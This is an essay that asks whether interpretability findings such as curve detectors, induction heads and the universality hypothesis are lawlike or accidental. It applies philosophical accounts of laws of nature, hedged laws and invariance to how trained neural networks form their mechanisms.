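# Can There Be Lawlike Generalisations About the Mechanisms Neural Networks Learn?

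## Learned mechanisms and the claim that they recur

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how much each step contributes to the next, and the largest language models have billions or trillions of them. The weights are set by an automatic procedure called training, not by a programmer, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network does its task well. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look inside the trained network and try to work out how it works.

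Researchers have found some of the same mechanisms in many different neural networks. Units that respond to curves appear in many image-recognition networks, and a small circuit for continuing repeated text appears in many language models. Training on pictures or text may generally produce these structures, in which case they should also appear in networks that nobody has trained yet. Or researchers may have looked only at a small group of closely related networks, and the structures may not appear outside that group. Philosophers call a generalisation lawlike if it gives grounds for expectations about unobserved cases, and accidental if it merely happens to hold of existing cases. Whether the findings about neural networks are lawlike or accidental is an open question, and much interpretability research depends on the answer.

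### From a recipe to a set of weights

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a training run. There is an architecture, the fixed plan of the network, which they write as a function f(x; θ) of an input x and the full set of weights θ. There is a dataset of examples. There is an objective L(θ), a number that gets smaller as the network does better on the data. And there is a learning rule, which starts from random weights and changes them over and over:

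θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the objective fastest. Subtracting a small multiple of it, set by the learning rate η, therefore adjusts the weights so that the objective falls slightly. Training stops after many thousands of these updates, and the weights θ at that point are the trained network. The optimiser is the software that applies the update rule, usually in a more elaborate form.

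The recipe is the architecture, the data, the objective, and the optimiser with its settings. It covers everything that people choose before the run starts except the seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and often the order of the examples. Repeating a recipe with the same seed produces the same weights, hardware quirks aside, but changing the seed produces different ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 extra runs with new seeds for Pythia, an open family of language models, which brought the collection to ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

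Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step. The paper identifies complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because the ingredients of training interact in a nonlinear, high-dimensional way and the outcome depends subtly on the settings. The update equation is an exact rule that governs training, but it doesn't refer to learned mechanisms such as curve detectors. To find out what a training recipe produces, researchers mostly have to train a network and examine it.

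Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets you tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but nobody programmed a language model to summarise a financial document in the particular way it does. Amodei borrows the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

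A learned mechanism is a structure inside a trained network that carries out an identifiable part of the network's computation and that was produced by training, not written by a programmer. "Mechanism" has roughly its ordinary philosophical sense here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism in that sense as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon.

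### Features, circuits and attention heads

When a network processes a picture, each unit (or neuron) takes on a value called its activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, often as a direction in that space.

The standard examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set much of the field's agenda. It describes a family of units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees. If you rotate a picture that activates one of these units, its response gradually weakens and the unit for the next orientation becomes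 active. Other units respond to unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of such cases, researchers now look for features in directions that combine many units as well as in single units.

Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" for both the property in the input (the curve) and the internal item that represents it (the unit or direction). Philosophers call the first the content and the second the vehicle. The definition above picks out the content. Two networks could both represent curves with quite different vehicles, so whether they "have the same feature" depends on which sense of the word you mean.

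A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform one computation. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 get their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer. Olah and colleagues examined the weights between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, and found that the positive weights lie along a curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the later detector. The researchers understood this arrangement well enough to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the learned one. Researchers have applied this demanding check to few circuits since.

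Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each token's position. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its results to them. Most parts of a layer work on one position at a time, but the attention heads do not. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their basic action as moving information from one token's position to another's.

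A head does this by computing a query, a key and a value vector from what is stored at each position. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position up to and including it, which gives each one a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, and adds it to the position being updated. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position contributes to the update, and the values carry the information that is moved.

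### How the induction circuit works

Take a text of the form A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens and the dots stand for whatever comes between. What comes next? If the text repeats itself, B. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two layers of attention heads learn a circuit that makes this prediction:

1. A head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position just before, and copies across which token stands there. The vector at B's position now contains two pieces of information: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
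2. At the final A, a head in the second layer computes its query from the present token, A. It computes its keys from what the first head wrote, so the key at each position encodes the token *before* that position.
3. The query for A fits the key at B's position, and most of the attention goes there.
4. The second head copies the token it attends to, which is B, and so raises the probability of B as the next token.

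The second head, the induction head, matches the current token A against keys that the first head has shifted by one position, so it attends to the token after the earlier A and copies that. Without the shift, it would attend to the earlier A itself and could only copy A again. The circuit needs two layers because the first head must write its information before the second can match against it. A network with one layer of heads is limited to fixed associations between particular tokens, learned from the statistics of its training text.

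*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where induction heads favour "sat on the mat" as the continuation. But many cruder mechanisms could make the same prediction, because the phrase is common in the training data. The earlier paper used a more telling test, a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though knowledge of English could not help.

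*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* later used the random-token test as its definition. A head counts if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. This defines induction heads by their behaviour, not by their wiring. The distinction matters because, as Elhage and colleagues mention, some transformers can use a second algorithm for the same job, depending on how they encode position. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words where the original kind copies single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

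### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks end up alike is older than the study of circuits. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture on the same pictures, from different random initial weights. The four reached almost identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers examined whether they had also learned the same features.

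Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not what it computes, so comparing units by position can't show whether two networks learned the same features. Li and colleagues instead paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated best with its own over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Every layer they compared this way had both units with near-perfect matches and units with no close match. They also found groups of units in two networks that covered the same small subspace of features but divided it up differently. For instance, one network might use six units to cover human faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching would leave one unit unmatched even though both networks cover the same features.

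Olah and colleagues generalised convergence into the universality hypothesis, the third of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They did not think correlations were enough to support it, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate well and still be different features. They wanted to characterise a feature properly in several networks and then show that the same pattern of weights builds it in each. So far, they had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four well-known architectures and in some networks trained on a different set of pictures. They rightly called this evidence anecdotal.

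They also wrote that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models one by one and "hope they stop changing every year". Between these extremes, some lessons would carry over to new networks and researchers would have to learn others afresh. They drew a comparison with cell biology, which would be a very different subject if every species had its own unrelated set of organelles.

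Later papers have restated the hypothesis in ways that are not equivalent. Olah and colleagues stated it for different models and different tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) requires only that different models learn similar features and circuits on similar tasks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) further restricts it to similar networks trained on similar data. Each version is easier to satisfy than the one before it, and so less useful for learning about an unfamiliar network.

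Chughtai and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie what the models learn, but each model implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary way.

In their main experiment, a small network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. The networks learned to convert each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and read the answer off the product. Several systems of matrices can be used for this. The simplest uses only the numbers 1 and −1 to record whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which helps but isn't enough to solve the task alone. Another uses four-by-four matrices. Over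 50 seeds, the networks most often learned these two systems, but some learned others, and the number of systems varied as well. The matrix algorithm appeared in every network they examined, across seven families of such tasks and two architectures. So the weak claim held in this setting, but the strong one failed, because networks that differed only in their seed learned different systems. Chughtai and colleagues still hope for a looser periodic table, a fixed list of possible features of which each network learns some.

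"Strong" and "weak" also have a second use. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a distinction by Bereska and Gavves, for whom strong universality means that all models necessarily converge on certain fundamental computational building blocks. Their weak version says that what a model learns depends on its task, data and architecture, and that models which share these will arrive at similar features. This distinction concerns how widely the similarity extends across models. Chughtai and colleagues' distinction concerns how finely you can describe a mechanism and still find it similar across models, and Barez and colleagues' distinction is much the same. If every network with one particular architecture and dataset learned exactly the same circuits, but a change of dataset changed them all, that would be strong universality by Chughtai and colleagues' standard and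 only weak universality by Bereska and Gavves's.

### From the networks examined to the rest

Chughtai and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from small, tractable networks will transfer to the large ones in actual use. If it doesn't, effort should go into automated tools that can analyse each large model directly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* already relies on a version of the hypothesis. It evaluates Anthropic's claims about its own proprietary models by experimenting on Llama 3.1 8B, a publicly available model from another company, and explicitly assumes weak universality in Bereska and Gavves's sense.

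Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the difficulty in terms of samples and populations. A psychologist who tests a few hundred people wants to learn about people in general, and has at least some idea of what a representative sample would look like. An interpretability researcher examines a few model instances, each with its own architecture, initial weights and training data. Trott finds no clear principles for deciding what population these instances represent, or which other models probably contain a circuit found in one.

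Most of the networks in the population have never been trained. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, which is a large sample by the standards of the field. But a seed stored as a 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so a single recipe defines billions of possible networks, and nobody will ever train more than a few of them. The population also includes networks from recipes that nobody has tried, including those for future systems. A survey of every existing network would not settle what these untrained networks would contain. Even if every transformer with two or more layers trained so far has learned induction heads, the next one might not.

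## What separates a law from an accident

Philosophers often introduce this question with a pair of sentences along these lines:

- No sphere made of gold is a mile or more across.
- No sphere made of uranium is a mile or more across.

As far as anyone knows, both are true of the whole universe, past and future, but the first is an accident and the second is arguably a law. Nobody has ever put that much gold together, though nothing about gold prevents it. Uranium has a critical mass, above which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, and this guarantees that a uranium sphere of that size will never exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* takes the point about uranium from van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989).

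The two sentences have the same grammar and neither mentions a particular place or time, so these features can't separate the law from the accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists five conditions that the main camps agree on. A law is a factual truth and not a logical one, it holds at every time and place, it contains no proper names, it is universal or statistical, and it has the form of a conditional ("if anything is an F, it is a G"). Karl Popper's example about the moa, an extinct flightless bird of New Zealand, meets all five. If n is the age in years of the longest-lived moa, then "No moa lives beyond the age of n years" is true. But it could easily have been false if a hunter had missed a healthy younger bird. Some philosophers still call the sentence a law, but most look for a further condition that would rule it out.

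Here is a matching pair about neural networks:

- The same group released every Pythia model.
- Every Pythia model forms an attention head that attends to the previous token.

The group is EleutherAI. The evidence for the second sentence is partial. Trott examined 36 Pythia runs, nine seeds at each of four sizes, and identified such heads by where they attend, without testing what they contribute to the model's predictions. Suppose that both sentences are true of every Pythia model, and that an unconnected university trains one more network from a Pythia recipe with a new seed. There is no reason to think EleutherAI would release it, but there is some reason to expect the attention head, because knowing the previous token helps a network predict the next one, which the training objective rewards.

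But both sentences contain a proper name. If "Pythia" stands for a fixed collection of released models, the university's network isn't one of them, and neither sentence covers it. To make a claim about that network, a researcher has to replace the name with a description, and several descriptions fit the collection. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that all 16 of the original models saw the same public data in the same order. The models also share a general architecture and a publisher. The researcher has to work out which of these facts matters for the head.

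*Laws of Nature* (Dretske, 1977) shows why the choice of description matters. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Suppose that all diamonds, and nothing else, are mined in a rock called kimberlite. Then everything mined in kimberlite has that refractive index, but it doesn't follow that this is a law. Replacing a description with another that fits exactly the same things keeps a generalisation true, but may not keep it a law. A survey of existing networks can't distinguish between two descriptions that fit exactly the same networks, so somebody has to train a network that fits only one of them.

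The main philosophical accounts of laws disagree about what a law has that an accidental generalisation lacks. Philosophers developed these accounts mostly with physics in mind, so the applications to learned mechanisms below are extrapolations, not claims the accounts' defenders have made.

### Laws as the best summary

John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey proposed early versions of the best-system account, and David Lewis developed it. Lewis considers different systems of true statements about all particular facts, past, present and future. Each system consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. A good system is both informative and simple, but making a system more informative often makes it less simple. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) defines a law as any regularity that belongs to the system with the best balance of the two.

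Chen (2024), in *Laws of Physics*, illustrates this with a world of charged particles and an electromagnetic field. One system lists the state of every point in space and time, which is extremely informative but far too long. Another contains only the axiom "Things exist", which is short but nearly empty. A third has six equations for how the field and the particles behave. It leaves out many details but implies a great deal, so it is the best system, and its equations are the laws of that world. The account also distinguishes the two sentences about spheres. Quantum theory, together with facts about the nature of uranium, plausibly implies that there are no mile-wide uranium spheres. The gold sentence would have to be an extra axiom and would add almost no information.

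Lewis noticed that the choice of vocabulary could undermine the competition between systems. For any system S, one can invent a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where S is true. "Everything is F" then expresses the whole system in one short axiom, however complicated S is, and every regularity becomes a law. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" causes similar trouble for predictions. Lewis therefore required the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Being an attention head isn't one of these, so a generalisation about attention heads could at best be a remote consequence of the fundamental laws. Chen describes a more relaxed version, due to Hicks and Schaffer, in which naturalness is weighed against a system's other virtues.

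With that relaxation, you could compare competing systems of truths about trained networks. A list of every circuit in every network would lose for the same reason as the list of every point in space. To qualify as a law, "Transformers trained on text form previous-token heads" would only have to belong to a short set of true principles that together implied much of what researchers find inside networks.

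Lewis's account also applies to recipes that nobody will ever run. Any universal statement about them is trivially true, as is any universal statement about unicorns. But science does recognise some laws without instances, such as Newton's first law, which describes bodies free of all forces. On Lewis's account, a statement without instances is a law only if it belongs to the best system. So a claim about recipes that are never run could be a law if it followed from a good theory of the networks that do exist.

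Critics object that simplicity and balance depend on human interests, which would make laws depend on us. Lewis worried about this too and called it the problem of "ratbag idealism". The problem is serious for physics but seems less damaging for a science of networks, which people design and study for their own purposes.

### Regularities that come from initial conditions

The planets of the solar system orbit in nearly the same plane. You could add this striking regularity to any true system with little loss of simplicity. But it comes from the conditions under which the solar system formed, and planets elsewhere could orbit differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin and John Roberts argue that the best-system account has no good way to keep such regularities from counting as laws.

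Lewis allows particular facts into the best system, perhaps including some about the Big Bang, but stipulates that only the system's regularities are laws. This doesn't obviously prevent accidents from counting as laws, because the system also contains everything its axioms imply. If the axioms included the initial state of the solar system, they would imply that the planets orbit in a shared plane, which is a regularity. A better defence is that one solar system is a tiny part of the universe, so a statement about its planets adds too little information to be worth including. Sometimes, though, it may be acceptable to count a fact about initial conditions as a law. Chen thinks the low-entropy (highly ordered) state of the early universe is a plausible candidate.

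Neither defence works well for neural networks. The counterpart of the initial conditions is the set of recipes that laboratories have chosen, and laboratories copy each other. Nearly all language models are transformers, so "Language models have attention heads" is short, almost always true, and informative about most of the networks it covers. It would do very well in a competition between systems, but it reflects a decision by designers, and nobody would call that decision a fundamental law. Unlike the planets' shared plane, a copied design choice can affect almost the whole population under study.

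That case is easy to spot because attention is part of the architecture. It is harder to spot cases where training produces a mechanism only because everyone has made the same choice. If every laboratory had encoded position in the same way, the second algorithm for repeated text that Elhage and colleagues mention might never have appeared, and the first would have looked universal. Trott points out that research and commercial interests determine which models exist, mostly without trying to cover the range of possible ones. So we would expect existing models to share a mechanism whether it is lawlike or depends on a common design choice.

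A supporter of the best-system account could reply that the best system would include a real theory of training, which would derive the mechanisms from the training recipe and so show which regularities depend on which choices. This is a fair reply, but researchers don't yet have such a theory for most learned mechanisms. Without one, a regularity's status could, oddly, depend on whether anybody ever uses a recipe that produces an exception. The exception would make the statement false, but if nobody ever trains it, the statement stays true and may earn a place in the system, even though what that recipe *would* have produced is the same in both cases.

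### Laws as connections between properties

Dretske, David Armstrong and Michael Tooley proposed a different account in the 1970s. On their view, a law is a relation between universals, the properties that different things can share, rather than a summary of what happens to particular things. If it is a law that Fs are Gs, being F necessitates being G, which Armstrong writes as N(F,G). Being a uranium sphere necessitates being less than a mile across, but being a gold sphere doesn't.

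Dretske compares this with a constitution. American law requires the president to consult Congress on certain matters. The requirement attaches to the office, so it would bind Sally Bickle if she became president, although she never will. You couldn't infer what she would have to do from a list of what actual presidents must do. Similarly, if the property F is linked to the property G, something that isn't F would be G if it became F.

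Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, argues that only relations of this kind can make statements of law true. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tooley imagines a world with ten types of particle, and so 55 possible pairings, counting each type with itself. Physicists have found a separate law for 54 of them. The remaining pairing is between types X and Y, whose particles never meet because of how they happen to be distributed. There still seems to be a law about what would happen if they did, but no particular event settles what it is. Followers of Lewis reply that the example begs the question, because it appeals only to people who already think that laws govern events and don't just describe them.

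Van Fraassen raised two problems for this account. The identification problem is to say what the relation N is. The inference problem is to show that when N holds between F and G, it follows that Fs are in fact Gs. Calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't solve either. Lewis wrote that a relation can't make the required connections just by having that name, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". Armstrong later answered that N is causation between types of event rather than between individual events. Critics still ask how one relation can solve both problems.

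For a generalisation about learned mechanisms to be a law, the account would require a property of the recipe to bring about a property of the trained network. "Networks from EleutherAI have previous-token heads" wouldn't qualify even if it were true, because the publisher's identity doesn't help produce the head. The right description would name the property that does. The account fits how many interpretability researchers talk, but it faces two difficulties. One is that Armstrong's universals correspond to the fundamental properties of physics, so any connection between a recipe and a circuit would have to derive from connections between those properties.

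The other difficulty is that, in the experiments by Chughtai and colleagues, the same recipe led to different systems of matrices with different seeds. The recipe therefore can't have necessitated any one of the systems that varied, though it may have made some more likely than others. Armstrong allows for laws that give a probability of necessitation. Chen finds this puzzling, because whether F necessitates G doesn't look like a matter of degree. A more natural candidate for what the recipe necessitates is the coarser fact that every network examined used the matrix algorithm.

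### Laws that do not reduce to something else

Other philosophers think there are laws but reject both explanations of what they are. Maudlin treats laws as basic features of reality that produce later states of the world from earlier ones. One argument for this view is that an empty, flat space-time is consistent with both Einstein's general theory of relativity and a rival theory of gravity, so two possible worlds could both be empty and flat but have different laws. If that is right, the facts about what happens don't always determine the laws. Hildebrand objects that laws taken as basic fail to explain why nature is uniform.

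Training has roughly the form Maudlin describes, since the update rule produces each set of weights from the one before. People wrote the rule, so it isn't a law of nature. But the comparison suggests a strict requirement for showing that a mechanism is lawlike. You would have to trace how the updates produce it from different starting weights, not just count how often it appears.

John Carroll analyses laws in terms of explanation. A law can't be a coincidence, and it has to hold because of nature itself. Suppose there are no gold spheres more than 1,000 miles across because the universe contains too little gold. This has an explanation, so it isn't a coincidence, but the explanation is an initial condition, the amount of gold, so it isn't a law. Carroll's account gives a better diagnosis of copied recipes than the best-system account does. If a mechanism appears in ten companies' models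 because all ten adopted one design, its recurrence is neither a coincidence nor a law about language models in general. There may still be a narrower law that this design leads to this mechanism.

Marc Lange defines laws through counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Take a set of truths that includes all its own logical consequences and contains no statements about what is or isn't a law. The set is stable if all its members would still have been true under any supposition that is consistent with the set. In symbols, with □→ for "if it had been the case that …, it would have been the case that …", a set Γ is stable if

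p □→ m

for every member m of Γ and every such supposition p that is consistent with Γ. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Laws and Lawmakers*, a review of Lange's book, describes a further requirement that the laws survive nested suppositions: if p had been the case, then if q had also been the case, they would still have held. The laws are the members of a stable set that doesn't include every truth.

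Even very robust accidents fail this test. Suppose a set contains the fact that EleutherAI released every Pythia model, but not the fact that a certain coin landed heads. Now suppose that either another group had released a Pythia model or the coin had landed tails. This is consistent with the set, because the coin could have landed tails while EleutherAI still released every model. But another group might have released one instead, so the fact about EleutherAI might not have held. Adding the coin's result to the set would rule out this case, but the same problem would arise with each accidental fact still left out, until the set contained everything.

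Lange's *Laws, counterfactuals, stability, and degrees of lawhood* (1999) states that an accident can hold under many suppositions, but that a law's invariance differs in kind, not just in degree. This standard is hard for learned mechanisms to meet. Previous-token heads might still have formed with a different seed, laboratory or order of data. But if designers had built in a fixed connection that gave each position direct access to the token before it, a head for the same job would have been of little use, and training might not have produced one. In that case, an unqualified generalisation that transformers trained on text form these heads would fail.

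You could restrict the generalisation to certain training recipes, or accept a weaker kind of stability. Lange proposes that the laws of inexact sciences, which hold only when other things are equal, need to form a set that is stable for the purposes of the field. Interpretability researchers would then have to say which changes of recipe matter for their purposes, which they rarely do.

Chen objects to Lange's ban on sets that contain every truth because the ban rules out, by definition, a world whose laws permit only one possible history. The laws of such a world would imply everything that happens in it. Many philosophers also think Lange has the order of explanation backwards, since laws seem to explain why counterfactuals are true.

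### Doing without laws

Some philosophers conclude that there are no laws of nature. Van Fraassen points to the failures of Lewis's and Armstrong's accounts, and thinks nobody has shown how belief in laws could be rational. Ronald Giere argues that the generalisations people call laws are mostly false as stated. Stephen Mumford argues that laws could govern properties only from outside, and that properties separate from their laws would have no clear identity. Barry Ward takes the milder position that calling something a law expresses an attitude towards it, namely that it is suitable for prediction and explanation.

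All of them face the difficulty that much else seems to depend on laws. For example, we believe that a dry match would light if you struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we believe this only because we take nature to be regular in certain ways, and that it would be arbitrary to keep such counterfactuals while rejecting laws.

Someone who denies that there are laws could still do interpretability research. They could describe the networks they have examined and model how training works without asking whether any generalisation is a law. On Ward's view, calling the previous-token generalisation lawlike would mean endorsing its use for the next training run. But whether the next network has a previous-token head is still a matter of fact, and a researcher still needs grounds for expecting one.

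### Counterfactuals, explanation and confirmation

Philosophers who believe in laws broadly agree on what laws should do, but not on what they are. Dretske lists six features of laws, three of which matter most for learned mechanisms.

Laws support counterfactuals. Dretske imagines that all dogs born at sea have been and will be cocker spaniels. This doesn't imply that dachshunds bred at sea would have cocker spaniel puppies. If someone told you the generalisation, you might draw that conclusion, but only because you assumed they knew of some strange mechanism behind it. Likewise, even if every transformer so far has a certain circuit, that doesn't by itself show that another transformer would have it if we trained one. The support for that conclusion has to come from whatever explains why the existing transformers have the circuit.

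Laws also help to explain their instances. Dretske denies that a bare generalisation can do this. He argues that the fact that every F is G doesn't explain why this F is G, just as "P and Q" doesn't explain Q. Maudlin raises a similar objection to Lewis, that a summary of events seems to depend on those events and so can't explain them. Barry Loewer replies that this isn't circular because there are two kinds of explanation. The events make the laws true, and the laws explain the events in the scientific sense. Either way, saying that other networks have the same circuit would be a poor explanation of why one network has it. A better explanation would show how the recipe leads to the circuit.

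Finally, instances confirm laws, in the sense that they make it more likely that unexamined cases will be similar. Suppose you toss a fair coin ten times and the first nine tosses are heads. The chance that all ten will be heads has risen from about one in a thousand to one in two. But the chance of heads on the tenth toss hasn't changed. The nine heads would make a tenth more likely only if they were evidence of something that explained them, such as a bias in the coin.

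How the cases are chosen also matters. Two dozen red marbles drawn at random from an urn are good evidence that the rest are mostly red, but they are poor evidence if somebody picked them out to show you. The seeds of the Pythia runs are fairly close to a random draw, since nobody appears to have chosen them for the mechanisms they would produce. Laboratories choose the recipes of existing models for performance, cost and familiarity, so those recipes are not a random sample.

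Goodman went further and held that *only* lawlike statements are confirmed by their instances. This seems too strong. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, there are a hundred men in a room, you ask fifty of them, and all fifty are third sons. You could reasonably become more confident that the next man is one too, though it is no law that men in that room are third sons. Perhaps somebody invited them for that reason. Similarly, finding the same mechanism in fifty language models would justify some confidence about a fifty-first from the same laboratories, even if the models agreed only because they shared a recipe. It would justify much less confidence about a model from a new recipe, just as the fifty third sons tell you little about a man who walks in from the street.

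## Laws that have exceptions or depend on history

A recipe with a learning rate of zero leaves the random starting weights unchanged, so the network learns no mechanisms. Therefore, no claim that a certain mechanism forms can hold for every recipe. Some realistic recipes are exceptions too. For example, a transformer with one layer can't form the induction circuit. So if laws allow no exceptions, there are no laws about which mechanisms networks learn.

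Biology, psychology and economics face the same difficulty. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and rising demand raises prices, but not in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) sets out three possible responses. The first is that these sciences have no laws and so explain nothing, which is hard to believe of medicine. The second is that they explain things without laws. The third is that their generalisations count as laws in a looser sense, because they support predictions and counterfactuals much as the laws of physics do.

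### Hedged laws and their dilemma

A hedged law holds only other things being equal, or *ceteris paribus*. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz separates two meanings of the phrase. A comparative law requires the other factors to stay the same. For example, heating a gas increases its volume if nothing else changes. An exclusive law requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses if no force except the Sun's pull noticeably affects them.

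Researchers can test a comparative law without knowing what all the other factors are. They randomly assign cases to two groups, change the factor of interest in one group, and compare the results. With neural networks they can do even better, because they can copy a recipe, change one setting and keep everything else exactly equal. But the claim that transformers form induction heads is mostly an exclusive law, meaning that the heads form unless something prevents them, and the problem is that "something" is unspecified.

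"Birds can fly" is not strictly true, because penguins, chicks and birds with broken wings can't. You could list these exceptions in the law, but however long the list, there could be another, so the law would probably still be false. If you write "birds can fly unless something stops them" instead, no bird could count against the law, because it amounts to "birds can fly unless they can't". Lange compares this with a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but adds a new condition after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on a sunny Tuesday", until the claim commits the runner to nothing.

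The same thing happens with induction heads. Suppose the law is that they form in any model with at least two layers, trained on ordinary text at a sensible learning rate. A designer could still add a component that copies repeated text directly, and the heads might then not form because they would be redundant. Adding "and nothing else prevents the heads from forming" would cover this case, but it would make the claim true by definition. Specifying the entire training recipe and the random seed would avoid exceptions, but then the law would cover only one network.

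### Attempts to give the hedge content

Jerry Fodor proposed that a science more basic than psychology could, at least in principle, supply the missing conditions. Psychologists may be unable to explain in their own terms why somebody fails to act on a desire, but neuroscientists or physicists might be able to. The extra condition, called a "completer", guarantees the outcome when combined with a detailed physical description of the case, though neither is enough alone. On Pietroski and Rey's weaker requirement, anyone who asserts a hedged law is committed to explaining each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence.

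Both proposals count too many generalisations as laws. Earman and Roberts pointed out that "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes Pietroski and Rey's test, because whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why. Yet being spherical has nothing to do with conducting. Neural networks make the problem worse. With the seed and hardware fixed, training is deterministic, so whenever a mechanism fails to form, the recipe and the starting weights fully explain why. "Other things being equal, networks trained in August form induction heads" would therefore apparently qualify as a law.

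Schurz takes the hedge to mean "normally". A law of this kind implies that most As are Bs, which you can test by counting. Schurz expects such laws in the life sciences because organisms that didn't work properly most of the time would not have survived. Networks don't go through selection quite like this, although laboratories do discard failed training runs. A claim about "most" networks also needs a defined population. The population is clear when the networks come from one training recipe run with different random seeds, but it is unclear when the claim covers different recipes.

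John Stuart Mill thought that laws describe tendencies. A rising balloon is consistent with the law that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, because the surrounding air counteracts the tendency. On this view, training on repetitive text might give a transformer a tendency to form induction heads even where something else outweighs it. Physicists can work out the result of competing tendencies by adding forces, but interpretability researchers have no comparable rule for the pressures at work in training. Peter Lipton raised the further problem that you still have to specify when the tendency will show itself, and a law hedged with "other things being equal" leaves out those conditions.

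Lange relies on the practice of each field instead. In island biogeography, the area law relates the number of species S in some group to the area A of the island they live on:

S = cAᶻ

The constants c and z in the species-area law depend on the group of species and the group of islands. The law fails for chickens kept in crowded sheds, but biogeographers don't mean it to cover farms. Scientists also ignore disturbances that are too rare to matter, as economists ignore comets. Nobody writes all these conditions down, but students learn them in their training. Appealing to such unwritten conditions is probably the best of the replies for an established science, but interpretability researchers have not yet settled which unusual training recipes their generalisations need not cover.

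### Invariance under intervention

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalisation can explain things without being a law, as long as it is invariant. An invariant generalisation relates changes in one variable, X, to changes in another, Y, and continues to hold under at least some interventions on X. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes X, affects Y only through X (if at all), and isn't correlated with other causes of Y.

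Barometer readings fall before storms because low air pressure causes both. If you nailed the needle at randomly chosen settings, the readings would no longer correlate with storms. So the correlation is not invariant under interventions on the barometer.

Woodward also considers the claim that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. The claim would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or if China had had another leader. But putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. Any accidental generalisation survives many irrelevant changes, so surviving them isn't impressive in itself.

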